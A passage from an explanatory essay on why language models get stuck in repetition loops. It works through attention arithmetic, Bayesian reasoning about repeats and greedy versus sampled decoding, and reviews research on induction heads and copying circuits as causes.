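$$a_k = \frac{k e^{\Delta}}{k e^{\Delta}+n-k}.$$

With a margin of 5 and a context of 1,000 tokens, one match receives 13 per cent of the attention, two receive 23 per cent between them and five receive 43 per cent. Every match points to the same next token, so all this attention supports another repeat.

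A perfectly calibrated predictor could behave similarly. Suppose that 1 text in 1,000 repeats a sentence indefinitely, and that in all other texts each sentence has a 1 per cent chance of repeating the one before it. Before any repeat, the chance that the next sentence repeats the last is about 1.1 per cent. It rises to 10 per cent after one repeat and 91 per cent after two, because each repeat is evidence that the text is one of the repetitive ones. This inference is correct for a text that someone else wrote, but when the model writes the text itself, a single accidental repeat can start a loop.

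The decoding method determines how easily the model escapes the loop. If every token of the loop has a probability of 99 per cent, random sampling will pick a different token after about 100 tokens on average. Greedy decoding stays in the loop as long as the repeated token remains the most probable.

### Whether induction heads cause the loops

According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), the two main explanations for loops are repetition in the training text and copying circuits in the trained network. In the main experiment for the first explanation, Li and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 on texts with different amounts of repetition and found that models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitively. They tested whether this link is causal by dropping attention to repeated words during training.

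These explanations are compatible, since repetition in the training text makes copying circuits useful. The same paper cites evidence that the frequency of repeated word pairs determines whether induction heads form. Training a model on less repetitive text may therefore reduce loops by producing weaker copying circuits. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to vary the strength of induction heads in models trained on the same text.

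The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more direct evidence for the role of induction heads in repetition. Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that repetition occurs when these heads outweigh the others in determining the output. Doan and colleagues (2025) traced repetition to particular neurons, many of which receive their input from induction heads and amplify the copying signal.

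But the survey also describes loops that don't seem to need induction heads. They appear very early in training, before the copying circuit develops. In these loops, attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks, and the repetition can continue without any repeated text in the prompt. If this account is right, weakening induction heads would prevent some loops but not all.

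*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) reduces repetition by switching off certain internal features. This shows that the features help produce repetition, but not what triggers it. The paper describes the cause as not fully understood.

Experiments that retrain a model can establish causes, but they usually cover only a few models and one training method. Results from GPT-2 don't establish why a current large model repeats itself in a loop, especially since instruction tuning greatly reduced unwanted copying in the tests by Liu and Chu. A good test would weaken induction heads in many independently trained models, let the models generate text freely, and measure how often loops start and how long they last. It would also need to check whether copy-suppression heads become less active when induction heads are weakened, because this could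 hide part of the effect.
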